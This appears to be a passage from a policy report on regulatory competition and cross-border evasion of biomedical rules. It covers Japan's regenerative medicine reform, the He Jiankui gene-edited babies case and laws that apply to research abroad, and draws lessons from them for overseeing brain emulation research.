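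After Japan's reform, foreign companies began turning to Japan. The British company Cell Therapy Ltd planned to enter the country to use what it called "a very innovative and appealing regulatory pathway". At a symposium near Tokyo in 2016, a British delegate explained how a company could combine the British and Japanese systems. It would try a treatment on a few people in Britain, then add a study of about six patients in Japan to obtain conditional approval and insurance payments. Meanwhile, it could run a randomised trial in Europe.

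Brokerage covers more than jurisdiction shopping because it includes governments changing their rules to attract a company. Another country cannot prevent such changes simply by monitoring its own researchers. But Sleeboom-Faulkner applies the concept so broadly, to private joint ventures, national laws and attempts to agree international standards, that it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

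### Competition or independent reform?

A government that copies another may be competing with it, or may think the other country has a good idea. Reforms can also have domestic causes. One account of Japan's reform begins with deaths among patients of a South Korean company operating in Japan, which led scientists to complain that the country had become a haven for foreign clinics. That could explain a second Japanese law, which made clinics register their treatments, but it doesn't explain why Japan let companies sell products earlier.

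Something similar happened in Taiwan, which in 2018 adopted rules based on Japan's. An explosion at a water park in 2015 burned about 500 people, and skin grown in Japan from patients' own cells helped to treat them. But Japanese and Taiwanese researchers had been promoting Japan's model in Taiwan since 2013, so the accident probably strengthened an existing campaign.

Documents from before a reform are better evidence than explanations given afterwards. If officials discussed a rival's approvals before deciding what to do, competition probably influenced them. Their reaction to bad results would also help distinguish learning from competition. A government learning from Japan should have lost interest as HeartSheet struggled, while one that was competing would care more about where companies were investing. The best test would compare many countries, including those that considered and rejected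 Japan's system.

The evidence for competition is strongest in Japan, where the comparison with Korea came before the law changed. In the United States, campaigners for REGROW used foreign competition as an argument, but the bill failed. Some countries also tightened their rules. In 2019, Australia restricted advertising and regulated more treatments made from patients' own cells. South Korea's new law that year shortened approvals but also required more long-term follow-up, after a scandal over a mislabelled gene therapy. Japan's regulator later began asking for more evidence before giving conditional approval.

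Together these cases support the claim that when one country loosens its rules, it encourages others to do the same, but they don't support the claim of a general race to the bottom. The effect on patients is less certain. In *Relaxing of regulations for regenerative medicines has cascading effect internationally*, Sleeboom-Faulkner told Allen (2019) that she would expect risks to rise under looser rules, "but it's hard to prove that".

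### The case for faster access

Supporters of faster access argue that regulators designed their rules for mass-produced pills and that the rules work poorly for living cells. Small companies also can't always afford large trials. The British delegate in Japan said that a treatment takes ten to twelve years to develop, while venture capital typically funds only two or three years. For someone with a fatal disease, an uncertain treatment now may be worth more than a proven one in ten years. A Japanese scientist who lobbied for the reform recalled having to yell, "Patients are waiting!"

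Some doctors do not accept the randomised trial as the only standard. Rosemann and Chaisinthop (2016), in *The pluralization of the international*, describe an association founded by a Beijing neurosurgeon in 2007 that prefers to compare patients before and after treatment. The association objects that a trial of surgery may require sham operations on patients who receive no treatment. Chan's position is more moderate. She argues that "unproven" covers both serious research and fraud, and that not all patients are helpless victims.

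Comparing patients before and after treatment is least reliable for the conditions that clinics treat most. Joint pain comes and goes, and people tend to seek help when it is at its worst, so many would improve without treatment. Conditional approval is better because the company must collect evidence and its permission expires. But once patients can get a treatment from their doctor, they have little reason to enter a trial that might not give it to them. Chan also points to ordinary drugs, whose makers do not always carry out the studies they promised.

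### Who would buy an emulation?

The clinics survived court cases and moves abroad because patients kept paying. Brain emulation has no comparable customers yet, only investors, donors and research funders. Its eventual buyers would partly determine how easily a team could avoid a review gate, though anything said about them now is speculation.

A drug company that paid to test compounds on an emulated brain would want regulators in its main markets to accept the results. Those regulators could refuse results from any emulation that lacked an approved review, wherever the computer was. Japanese companies face a similar constraint, because conditional approval in Japan does not entitle them to sell a treatment abroad.

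A dying person who hoped to live on as an emulation would be more like a stem cell clinic's patient. They might travel anywhere and pay in advance, and they could not check the product first because mapping a brain destroys it. Their family might not be able to tell whether the emulation was real, because a simulation trained on letters and recordings could also sound convincing. The customer's home regulator would have little power over the seller.

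Florida's stem cell law may already cover some brain emulation work by accident. Under it, a physician commits a felony by taking part in selling "computer products created using human cells". Legislators probably meant computers that contain living neurons, but a prosecutor might try to apply the phrase to a model built from scanned human brain tissue. The offence applies only to physicians, so an emulation company could avoid it by keeping them out of the work.

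## Was the He Jiankui case a failure of borders or of enforcement?

Three children born in China are the only people publicly known to have had their DNA edited as embryos. He Jiankui, the scientist responsible, worked in his own country, broke its rules and went to prison. His case differs from those of the stem cell clinics and fertility doctors who moved abroad, who mostly looked for a place where their work would be lawful. But foreign scientists advised him, knew his plans and in one case reportedly joined in, and some writers treat the experiment as research that ended up in China because enforcement there was weak.

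### From recruitment to conviction

He Jiankui earned his doctorate in biophysics at Rice University and did further research at Stanford. In 2012 he set up a laboratory at the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) gives the fullest account of the experiment. He Jiankui used an AIDS advocacy group in Beijing to look for couples in which the husband had HIV. Two couples met him at the university on 10 June 2017 and agreed to take part, and six more joined later.

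He planned to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. His team created embryos by IVF, edited them with CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, and transferred some to the women's wombs. The team also washed the sperm, which reliably removes HIV, so the babies did not need editing to avoid their fathers' virus. At best, the edit would protect them from catching HIV later in life.

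The first transfer failed, but one woman was pregnant by April 2018 and gave birth to twin girls that October. He Jiankui himself said that one twin did not have the edit in both copies of the gene and so would not be protected. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds that neither girl had the intended change, a deletion of 32 DNA letters, and that the procedure altered other parts of their genomes.

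The news broke on 26 November 2018, and two days later He Jiankui told a summit in Hong Kong that a second woman was pregnant. Investigators from Guangdong province published preliminary findings in January, and SUSTech dismissed him the same day. The National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019) summarises the findings. Of the other six couples, one had dropped out and five had not conceived.

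On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou. All three pleaded guilty. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that the court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000). The court also confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

### A ban with almost no penalties

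China had prohibited this kind of work since 2003. That year a team including John Zhang, who later made the embryo in the New York and Guadalajara case, reported a pregnancy in China from an early form of mitochondrial replacement. None of the three fetuses survived. According to Johnson and Bowman, the health ministry quickly issued guidelines that banned both the technique and gene editing in infertility treatment. Separate guidelines on embryonic stem cells that year prohibited placing a genetically modified embryo in a womb.

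Neither document was a statute. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, explain that breaking such rules often led only to a warning or a notice of criticism, and that the stem cell guidelines specified no charge or sentence. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* lists two more sets of rules that He Jiankui broke, on ethics review and biotechnology safety, and finds the same weakness in both.

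Prosecutors therefore used Article 336 of the criminal law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a licence. None of the three defendants had one. The charge concerned their qualifications more than the editing, so it is unclear whether it would have worked against a licensed fertility doctor who had done the same thing. Liu (2020), in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, notes that Chinese law treats an offence punished by three years or less in prison as minor, while similar conduct could bring up to ten years in Britain and twenty in France.

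### How the safeguards failed

The application for ethics approval, dated 7 March 2017, went to HarMoniCare, a private women's and children's hospital in Shenzhen. It carried the signatures of seven committee members. After the news broke, the hospital said the committee had never met to discuss the study and someone had probably forged the signatures. The investigators and the court also found the approval was fabricated, although Cohen points out that the investigators published no evidence for their findings.

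The approval would have been a poor safeguard even if the signatures had been real. The committee's chairman was an administrator at the hospital and had once been a director of Direct Genomics, He Jiankui's DNA sequencing company. Zou and colleagues cite a Chinese professor's criticism that members of such committees often hold other posts in the same institution and have no training in ethics review. National and regional committees only advised on policy, so nobody above the hospital was responsible for confirming that the approval was genuine.

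China's rules on assisted reproduction might have stopped the experiment by accident. They barred people with HIV, so a blood test should have excluded every husband in the study, but the investigators found that the team substituted blood from healthy people. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* states that many of the IVF technicians and obstetricians likely did not know what the study involved. HarMoniCare denied taking any part in the clinical work.

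SUSTech said it was unaware of the project, even though the first consent meeting took place on its campus. This is possible, since universities do not usually monitor who books a conference room. The university had recruited He Jiankui as much for being an entrepreneur as for being a professor. Chen and colleagues report that he owned or held large stakes in several companies, so he could pay for staff and equipment without asking the university for a grant.

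The investigators concluded that He Jiankui had financed the experiment himself. China's main science funding body does not support gene editing for reproduction, but a self-funded experiment would not have needed its money. The Scientist later reported that the trial may have had government funding, in which case a funder also failed to notice.

The experiment came to light mainly through a trial registry, a public database where researchers are supposed to describe their studies. He Jiankui entered the experiment in the official Chinese registry on 8 November 2018, after the twins' birth. The journalist Antonio Regalado found the entry and published the story within three weeks. Registration before recruitment would have given outsiders well over a year to object, but nobody had required the clinic to have a registry number before transferring an embryo.

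### About sixty people knew

Ryan Ferrell, a publicist who worked for He Jiankui, counted about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening. Cohen interviewed several of them. For *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, Choi and Marchione (2019) obtained emails from one of them, Craig Mello.

| Person | What they knew, and when | Response |
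|---|---|---|
| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | The plan, August 2017 | Told him to deal with the ethics; approached investors for a later company |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford paediatrician | The plan, January 2018 | Argued against it for at least half an hour and assumed he had succeeded |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford bioethicist | The plan, by January 2018 | Tried to slow him down |
| Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford | The plan, early on; the pregnancy, April 2018 | Advised against the plan, then urged him to get proper approval; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
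| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate | The pregnancy, April 2018 | Objected and asked to hear no more; stayed an adviser to Direct Genomics |
| Pei Duanqing, stem cell scientist in Guangzhou | The pregnancy, a few months before the summit, according to two unnamed sources | Criticised it strongly |

Most of these people disapproved, several of them forcefully, but they told He Jiankui in private and none of them made the experiment public. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that some defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. That is believable for Porteus, who heard about a plan and thought he had talked He Jiankui out of it, but it does not excuse people who knew of the pregnancy. The second pregnancy was still at an early stage in late November 2018, so a warning that reached the Chinese authorities in the spring might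 have prevented the third birth.

Chen and colleagues argue that the confidants had a professional duty to report the experiment and were partly complicit because they did not. They point out that the work stopped as soon as it became public. They also acknowledge the reasons for keeping quiet. Scientists expect their correspondence to stay confidential, and someone who exposes a colleague may lose collaborators. Most of the confidants worked outside China and may not have known its rules, and there was no obvious body to report to.

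*International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposes creating an international body to receive reports of such experiments, and the World Health Organization has made a similar recommendation. Such a body would have helped someone in Mello's position more than someone in Lombardi's, who was interested in the business. Silence was also a problem within China. Yu Jun, a prominent Chinese geneticist, sat through the first consent meeting. He told Cohen that what was happening in the room "was not my business", and said he had not known about the plan to implant edited embryos.

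### The professor at Rice

Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor at Rice, was the foreign scientist most closely linked to the experiment. Deem was at the first consent meeting and told the Associated Press he thought the participants could understand the risks. His lawyers later said he did not meet the parents of the edited children or anyone else whose embryos the team edited.

Other reports suggest Deem had a larger role. STAT's *American Scientist Played More Active Role In ‘CRISPR Babies’ Project* (2019) reported that a paper submitted to *Nature* listed Deem as senior author. In a 2022 update to *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, Williams cited another STAT report that Deem had regularly received data about the research subjects, including DNA sequences from the edited children. Deem denied this through his lawyers.

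Rice University told CNN that it had known nothing about the work and was opening a full investigation (*Rice professor under investigation for role in 'world's first gene-edited babies'*, 2018). It also said that the experiment, as the press described it, broke its rules on scientific conduct "regardless of where it was conducted" (CBS News, *Rice University investigates scientist who worked with researcher on gene-editing babies*). So Rice, at least, held that its rules still applied to a professor working in China.

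But the university could apply those rules only after it learned what he had done, and it did so in private. The Rice Thresher's *Rice Ph.D graduate known as ‘CRISPR Baby’ scientist sentenced to three years* (2020) found no public update more than a year after the inquiry began. Deem eventually left Rice. Stanford finished its review sooner and cleared Quake, Hurlbut and Porteus, but it released no details either. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) criticized American universities and researchers for giving incomplete or equivocal accounts. Without the findings, other universities cannot learn what a supervisor or adviser should have done differently.

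### Did the work go to China because enforcement was weak?

There is little sign that He Jiankui went to Shenzhen for looser rules. He applied to SUSTech in 2011, before anyone had shown that CRISPR could edit genomes, so he can hardly have gone there to edit embryos. He later said that he was drawn mainly by Shenzhen's generous support for start-ups.

He also passed up the easier legal route. The law professor Henry Greely, interviewed for Stanford Law School's *The First Gene-edited Babies*, said that most countries had no specific law against what he did. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey which found that no country permitted it and that 70 of 96 had clear policies against it, but policies can be as weak as China's were. Someone trying to exploit a legal gap would have gone to a country without a ban, where he would not have needed a forged approval.

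He Jiankui did consider moving abroad as a later stage of the business. In August 2017 he asked Lombardi to find investors for a company offering "genetic medical tourism", based in China or in Thailand, where regulation might be more favourable. A year later he and John Zhang discussed opening a clinic in China, and a source told Cohen that they met officials in Hainan, an island province that wants to become a centre for medical tourism. Zhang called the talks a brainstorm and said he had nothing to do with the edited babies. The plans collapsed with the scandal, but they suggest that a successful first experiment would have led to jurisdiction shopping.

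The opposing view is that China's weak enforcement attracted the experiment. Zou and colleagues report that some people call the case "ethics dumping", sending research to a country with looser rules because stricter ones would block it. Chen and colleagues describe a permissive climate in which officials and universities rewarded "world firsts" and some review boards existed mainly for show. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, at first celebrated the births online as a historic breakthrough, then deleted the article.

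This explains why an ambitious scientist already in Shenzhen might have expected praise and seen little risk of punishment, but it does not show that anybody sent the experiment there. The term "regulatory arbitrage" would fit Deem better if STAT's account of his role is correct. He would have been taking part abroad in work he could not lawfully do in the United States, because the FDA could not approve such a pregnancy. Even then, nothing published suggests that Deem chose the location.

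A third explanation is that scientific leaders set vague standards. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. When summit organisers asked He Jiankui about these criteria and similar British principles, he said he had complied with all of them. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, William Hurlbut's son, thinks the committee should have drawn a clearer line. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the summit, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have stopped him. She is probably right, because he had already ignored a Chinese ban. Still, his answer shows the risk of letting researchers judge for themselves whether they meet a list of criteria.

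Enforcement was therefore the main failure. China had a rule that covered the experiment, but a forged document and blood samples from other people were enough to get past it. Borders made the failure worse. Professors in California and Massachusetts knew about the work from emails but had no power in Shenzhen, while the Chinese authorities, who could have stopped it quickly, apparently did not know about it. Some officials may have known, however, because Cohen obtained a text message in which He Jiankui said he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a local official, who did not reply to Cohen's questions.

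### What China changed

In December 2020, China passed an amendment to its criminal law that makes it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos. The maximum sentence is seven years, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *In his own words* (2024). Prosecutors should no longer need to rely on a missing medical licence. The Civil Code also gained an article on research with human genes and embryos that year. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* says the forgery convinced the government that ethics review was not enough without legal penalties.

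The government also set up a national science ethics committee and, in 2023, widened the rules on ethics review. Guidelines from July 2024 state that any clinical research on heritable editing is currently irresponsible and not allowed, but that it could be allowed later if scientists solve the safety problems and society broadly agrees.

These changes make a repeat of the 2018 experiment riskier, but a recent case raises doubts about how well Chinese hospitals apply the rules. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl in Shanghai died days after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment for a mild developmental condition. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) reports that the hospital approved the treatment before toxicology results showed liver and kidney damage in monkeys, that the consent form did not mention a risk of death, and that the researchers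 published their preclinical work without disclosing that she had died. An investigation in *Science* made the case public in July 2026. The city government then confirmed the lapses, and the lead scientist lost his job, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). The treatment did not involve embryos, so the new offence did not cover it, but the review failed in a similar way and journalists again exposed the failure.

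He Jiankui has returned to research since leaving prison. In 2024 he said he was living on private donations from Chinese and American companies, which he would not name, and had turned down offers to resume his earlier work in countries with lax rules. By January 2026 his plans had changed. Slashdot's *He Went To Prison for Gene-Editing Babies* summarises an interview in which he said he had raised $7 million, opened a laboratory in Beijing and hoped to edit embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease. Because China bans such trials, he intended to hold them in South Africa. He also said the three girls were healthy and at primary school, though nobody outside China appears to have confirmed this.

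South Africa published guidelines in 2024 that Zou and colleagues describe as more encouraging towards heritable editing than those of other countries, but that does not mean it would approve his trial. He may also be unable to travel there. According to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he told reporters in 2025 that China would not renew his passport. No trial appears to have begun by early December 2026. A trial in South Africa would be jurisdiction shopping, unlike the original experiment, and China's tougher law would be part of the reason for it.

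Others could try as well. Greely told the Financial Times that hundreds or thousands of scientists could have done the experiment "if they had the money and stupidity to do it" (*Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet*, 2026).

### Early warning in a small field

Brain emulation is a small field, so news of a secret project would probably spread. A team planning to run an emulated mammal without review would need advice, brain data or staff from people who know one another, and some of them would hear about the plan long before any inspector did. This is an inference from one case in another field, but He Jiankui's sixty confidants suggest that even a researcher with a lot to hide will talk to people whose approval he wants.

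Their knowledge would be useful only if they had somewhere to report it. A worried colleague could tell the team's university or funder today, but a start-up with private investors may have neither. The colleague would also need to know what should be reported. He Jiankui's confidants had an easy case, because scientific bodies had said for years that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Most of the confidants still treated it as a private matter. Nobody has set a comparable limit for emulation, so a scientist who heard that a colleague was about to switch on an emulated mouse brain could not be sure anything was wrong.

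## Should a country's rules follow its researchers abroad, and can they?

Many scientists and patients who went abroad for embryo work broke no law by going, because their home country's rules didn't apply there. A government can write laws that do apply abroad, and a few have. Whether a government should do this depends largely on who gets hurt, which is hard to determine for embryos and even harder for emulations.

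### Three arguments about crossing a border

The Australian law professor Loane Skene (2007), in *Undertaking Research in Other Countries*, describes an Australian scientist who wants to clone a human embryo and take stem cells from it. Skene treats this as unlawful in Australia but lawful in Britain. She thinks it is permissible for the scientist to do the work in Britain and bring the cells or the data home, and she says the same of the great majority of research that scientists take abroad.

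Skene sorts conduct on a scale she calls a national "ethico-legal barometer". Red acts are those a country punishes even when its citizens commit them abroad, such as sex with children or making chemical weapons. Acts it bans only on its own soil are orange, and acts it permits are yellow or green. Skene reads an orange ban as a sign that the public is divided. She reasons that parliament would extend the ban to conduct abroad if people condemned the act strongly enough and scientists seemed likely to travel for it. Where parliament hasn't done so, she thinks good scientific and ethical review in the host country should reassure objectors.

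Skene draws on the Hinxton Group, 60 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, journal editors and others from 14 countries who met near Cambridge in 2006. They agreed unanimously on principles for stem cell research across borders, including that a country's laws on such research should not apply abroad. But Skene admits that the group avoided the most disputed question, whether anyone may create embryos for research. She also admits that Australian inspectors can demand a project's records at home but not in another country.

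The barometer is also unreliable when a parliament hasn't applied a ban abroad, because it may never have considered doing so or may doubt that it could enforce the ban there. The lack of a law that applies abroad is therefore poor evidence of what people think, especially about brain emulation, where there is hardly any law to extend. Skene's examples are more helpful. She puts research that causes severe animal suffering, especially for cosmetics, just short of the red zone, and a painful experiment on an emulated mouse would belong in the same place if the mouse could feel the pain.

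The Belgian bioethicist Guido Pennings (2009), in *The green grass on the other side*, defends people who travel for fertility treatment that their own country forbids. He accepts that a majority may write its values into law, but argues that a ban leaves out the minority's values and that a tolerant majority should make room for them, ideally with a more flexible law. If it won't, he thinks it should at least let people go elsewhere. He also assumes that a government could control what its citizens do abroad only by restricting their movement and invading their privacy.

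On this view, travel is a peaceful outlet for moral disagreement. Pennings also thinks that it makes laws milder. The Swiss government, for example, opposed a proposed ban on most IVF because couples would go to neighbouring countries. The legal scholar Richard Storrow, by contrast, argues that travel lets governments pass stricter laws, because the people most affected leave instead of protesting.

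Italy gives some support to both. A 2004 law there banned treatment with donated eggs or sperm. According to a survey of a limited number of foreign clinics, 1,066 Italian couples went abroad before the law and 4,173 in 2006. The government recognised couples who used donors abroad as the legal parents of their children, which suggests it expected them to go. Yet opposition continued at home. More than 12 million Italians voted in referendums on the law, and 80 to 90 percent of them wanted to relax it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. Pennings, de Wert and colleagues add in *ESHRE Task Force on Ethics and Law 15* that travel embarrasses a government only if people hear about it, and infertile couples usually keep it private.

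Letting people go abroad to avoid their own country's rules is harder to defend when it hurts others. Pennings describes a Romanian clinic whose egg donors could not read and received no information about the risks. They signed contracts promising never to see another doctor if they became ill. The clinic was breaking Romanian law, but nobody was supervising it.

In *Circumvention Tourism* (2012), the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen argues that a country should often punish citizens who go abroad to do what it forbids. He assumes that the ban is justified and asks why crossing a border should make a difference. He imagines a country called Murder Island, where killing is legal. If one American travels there with another and kills him, most people would want the United States to prosecute. The killer enjoyed American protection abroad and could have given up his citizenship first, and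 the victim had a claim to the protection of the same laws. If the United States did nothing, anyone who could afford the trip could escape the ban.

Cohen allows exceptions. A country might not apply its law abroad if the other country threatened serious retaliation. It might also tolerate travel if stopping it would lead influential people to overturn the ban at home, so that more people died overall. It should usually overlook differences of detail between the two countries' laws, such as whether someone attacked in a holiday home must try to retreat before using force.

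Cohen then turns to countries that ban abortion because they regard a fetus as a person, and concludes that they have strong reason to prosecute citizens who have abortions abroad. Pennings would defend the same journey. Readers who reject Cohen's conclusion may be objecting to the ban itself, which he asks them to accept for the sake of argument. But that assumption limits what he can prove, because governments are sometimes wrong about contested bans, and travel protects some people from the mistake. Cohen replies that it protects only those who can afford to travel.

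His case is weaker when the supposed victim is a citizen of the other country. If Turkey bans surrogacy to protect surrogates, and a Turkish couple hires an Indian woman whose government permits it, India has already decided that she does not need Turkey's protection.

### Does an emulation count as a victim?

Suppose a country requires independent review before anyone runs an emulated mammal, and a scientist goes abroad to avoid the review. If the emulation can suffer, it suffers just as much in a foreign data centre. It did not choose to be run there, and no other government is likely to protect it. The nearest case in Cohen's article is a stateless man killed on Murder Island. Cohen thinks the killer's citizenship is enough reason for the United States to act, although the reason is weaker than if the victim were American too. A country could act without first deciding that an emulated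 mouse is a person, just as it can outlaw cruelty to animals without deciding that animals are persons.

But cruelty laws also raise a problem of consistency. Skene notes that Australia did not punish its scientists for animal experiments abroad, even ones that most Australians would condemn. A country that lets its scientists do painful work on living mice overseas needs a reason to be stricter about emulated mice. The best reason is probably scale, since one team could run thousands of copies of an emulated mouse without breeding or housing any animals.

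If the emulation cannot suffer, running it abroad does not hurt it, and the review at home is not needed for its sake. The outlet defence then works well, because scientists who think the rule is mistaken can continue abroad, and the country that made it loses only some research. That country may still have to protect people, such as patients whose brain recordings the team used.

Nobody knows which of these is true, and Pennings and Cohen would treat the uncertainty differently. Pennings applies his argument to abortion, where people disagree over whether there is a victim, so he could say that a dispute over emulations also calls for an outlet. Cohen considers a country whose undecided voters think the chance that fetuses are persons is just high enough to justify a ban. He argues that this country should not defer to another country's opinion, because it would not defer about newborn babies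 or people with profound mental disabilities.

Those comparisons are too favourable to Cohen's argument. Hardly anyone doubts that a newborn can suffer, and a court can establish that someone has hurt one. A prosecutor could not show that an emulation had felt anything, so a prison sentence would punish harm that may not have happened. That is a good reason to start with a milder rule, such as a duty to report work abroad and have it reviewed there.

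Cohen's exception for differences of detail would cover a country that arranges its review gate differently for the same purpose. If the host country has an independent committee that can refuse permission, the scientist's own government can reasonably accept its decision. If the host has no review, the two countries disagree about whether review is needed at all, and the home government has a stronger reason to object.

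### Territory and nationality

Criminal law usually applies to acts committed on a country's own territory. American courts look for evidence that Congress intended a statute to apply abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023). In Australia, Skene explains, the text of a statute has to state that it applies abroad.

International law also lets a country make rules for its own citizens wherever they are, which lawyers call the nationality principle. Cohen concludes that it generally permits countries to punish their citizens for seeking forbidden treatment abroad, but does not require them to. In the best-known American example, a citizen or permanent resident who travels abroad and pays for sex with someone under 18 faces up to 30 years in prison, even if it was legal there. Germany's criminal code covers abortions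 abroad if the offender is German and lives mainly in Germany. This German rule counts against Skene's claim that countries apply their laws abroad only to acts that almost everyone condemns.

China's criminal law also applies to its citizens abroad, although prosecutors may drop cases in which the maximum sentence is three years or less. The new offence of implanting edited embryos carries a longer maximum. So if He Jiankui ran his planned trial in South Africa, he might face charges at home even if South Africa had approved it.

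A country can sometimes apply its rules to work abroad without relying on the researcher's nationality, because it may claim jurisdiction over a crime that someone begins on its territory and completes elsewhere. American regulators, for example, could object to John Zhang's work on the eggs because he did it in New York. They could raise a similar objection if a team prepared an emulation in Boston and ran it overseas.

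Other principles limit these powers. An influential American summary of foreign relations law requires jurisdiction to be reasonable, taking into account how closely the act is connected to each country and whether the countries' rules conflict. Criddle, in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, argues that each people's right to govern itself limits what other countries may regulate on its territory. Within the United States, Cohen thinks it far from clear that a state could punish its residents for what they do beyond its borders, so a New York law on emulation might not apply to a New York scientist working in Texas.

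Skene is probably right that such laws are rare because people do not condemn the research strongly enough, but enforcement is also an obstacle. The witnesses and records are in a country where the work was lawful, so its police have little reason to help. A law based on nationality also does not apply to a team's foreign members, who can do the forbidden step in place of the colleague it covers.

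### German scientists before 2008

Skene wrote in 2007 that no country had tried to extend its law on embryonic stem cell research directly to work abroad. But German scientists could not be sure that their country's Stem Cell Act applied only within Germany. Anyone who used embryonic stem cells without a permit could be imprisoned or fined, and the Act did not specify where the use had to take place.

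In slides for the Deutscher Ethikrat (2009), Germany's national ethics council, the law professor Jochen Taupitz set out two questions that the old wording had left open. The first was whether "use" included use abroad. The second was whether a German court could hold a scientist in Germany responsible for what a foreign collaborator did, if the research was legal where it took place. This question arose because German law can punish someone who helps from Germany with an act abroad, even if the act is legal there. Taupitz saw a considerable risk of prosecution in any cross-border cooperation.

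The German Research Foundation, the country's main research funder, asked a law firm in Bonn and a Max Planck institute in Freiburg for a legal opinion. The opinion warned that working with foreign colleagues who were producing embryonic stem cells would be illegal, according to Stafford's *Germany drafts stem cell plan*. The Scientist's *DFG seeks to clarify stem cell rules* reported that professors had to be especially careful abroad, because most of them are public officials and German criminal law applies to officials who travel abroad on duty.

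Scientists might face prosecution even for advising overseas colleagues on new cell lines, and Stafford, in *Stem cell collaboration illegal*, suggested that leaving Germany might be the only legal option for those who wanted to produce lines. A law meant to restrain German scientists' work abroad therefore gave some of them a reason to move there. Deutsche Welle's *German Scientists Go Abroad to Pursue Stem Cell Research* also described collaborators' fear of prosecution.

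No German scientist appears to have gone to prison for work abroad, so the law had its effect mainly by making scientists cautious. The sponsors of a reform bill in the Deutscher Bundestag (2008), Germany's parliament, wrote that someone who never touched the cells could be at risk merely by joining an international project. Peter Andrews of the University of Sheffield coordinated ESTOOLS, a stem cell project funded by the European Union. He told CORDIS, the EU's research information service, that scientists in Europe could not freely exchange staff and cell lines despite their common funding. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that Germans declined to join. Germany's low share of embryonic stem cell papers may reflect such losses, but the restrictions on work inside the country could also explain it.

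An expert who gave evidence to the Bundestag objected that, under the constitution, criminal law must let researchers know reliably when they are breaking it. Parliament solved most of the problem in 2008 by limiting the offence of unlicensed use to cells that are in Germany. A German could then work with newer cell lines in a British laboratory. But a researcher who helped from Germany to make a new line abroad probably still ran a legal risk under the Embryo Protection Act.

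A vague law on emulation could do the same damage. If it punished anyone who "took part" in unreviewed work abroad, it might cover a programmer who had fixed an error in shared software, or an anatomist whose published connectome someone else had used. A law that applied only to people who fund, direct or run an emulation would leave most contributors alone. Germany's solution, which depends on where the material is, would be harder to copy because a program, unlike a cell line in a freezer, may run in several countries at once.

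### Italy's law on surrogacy

In October 2024 Italy's parliament deliberately extended a criminal law to acts abroad, something Germany had done by accident. Italian law already punished surrogacy in Italy with three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. Law 169 of 2024 applies those penalties to Italian citizens who commit the offence abroad. The offence includes organising or advertising surrogacy, so an Italian agent or doctor who arranges it could be liable along with the couple. The law does not apply to foreign clinics or surrogates.

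Italy's law depends on nationality, so it is misleading to call surrogacy a "universal crime", as supporters did. Universal jurisdiction allows any country to prosecute a few very grave crimes, such as piracy and genocide, whoever commits them. Italy's law also shows how quickly Skene's barometer can move, since surrogacy was one of her examples of a practice that countries banned at home but tolerated abroad.

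Italian officials have one advantage in enforcing the ban on surrogacy abroad, because a couple who comes home with a baby and a foreign birth certificate needs to register the child. But two men with a newborn attract questions that a man and a woman may never face, so the law could fall unevenly on people who did the same thing. It is too new for anyone to judge from the number of convictions whether it deters people. The law has little effect on legitimate research, because it covers one practice and no laboratory work. It does more harm to families, since a conviction punishes the parents of a child who already lives with them.

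A scientist returning from an unreviewed emulation project would have nothing to register. Officials would have to learn of the work from a publication, a colleague's report or the scientist's own account, and a scientist who expected prosecution would have good reason not to publish.

Other countries have put pressure on doctors at home who help patients go abroad. Pennings reports that German doctors could not formally refer patients abroad for treatment that was illegal in Germany, and Swiss doctors could not even give out the addresses of foreign providers. These rules are easier to enforce because the doctors are within the country's jurisdiction. But some Irish doctors who feared prosecution over embryo testing worked around the risk by having the patient contact the foreign clinic, which then asked the Irish clinic for the records. Patients who did not know how to search for a good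 clinic lost the most.

### Britain's control over embryos

British law controls the export of embryos but does not restrict people who travel abroad. A fertility clinic may send eggs, sperm or embryos abroad only as the HFEA directs. Broadly, the people whose eggs and sperm are involved must consent in writing, the receiving clinic must meet quality standards, and the intended use must be lawful in Britain. For anything else, the clinic needs special permission from the HFEA. The rule applies to whoever holds the material, regardless of nationality. A British couple who have their embryos made in Spain do not need the HFEA's approval.

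The HFEA can enforce this through the clinic's licence, so it rarely needs the police. But it has to justify a refusal. It refused to let Diane Blood take her dead husband's sperm to Belgium for treatment because he had never given written consent. In 1997 the Court of Appeal told it to reconsider, partly because the HFEA had given too little weight to her right under European law to seek treatment in another member state. The HFEA then allowed the export.

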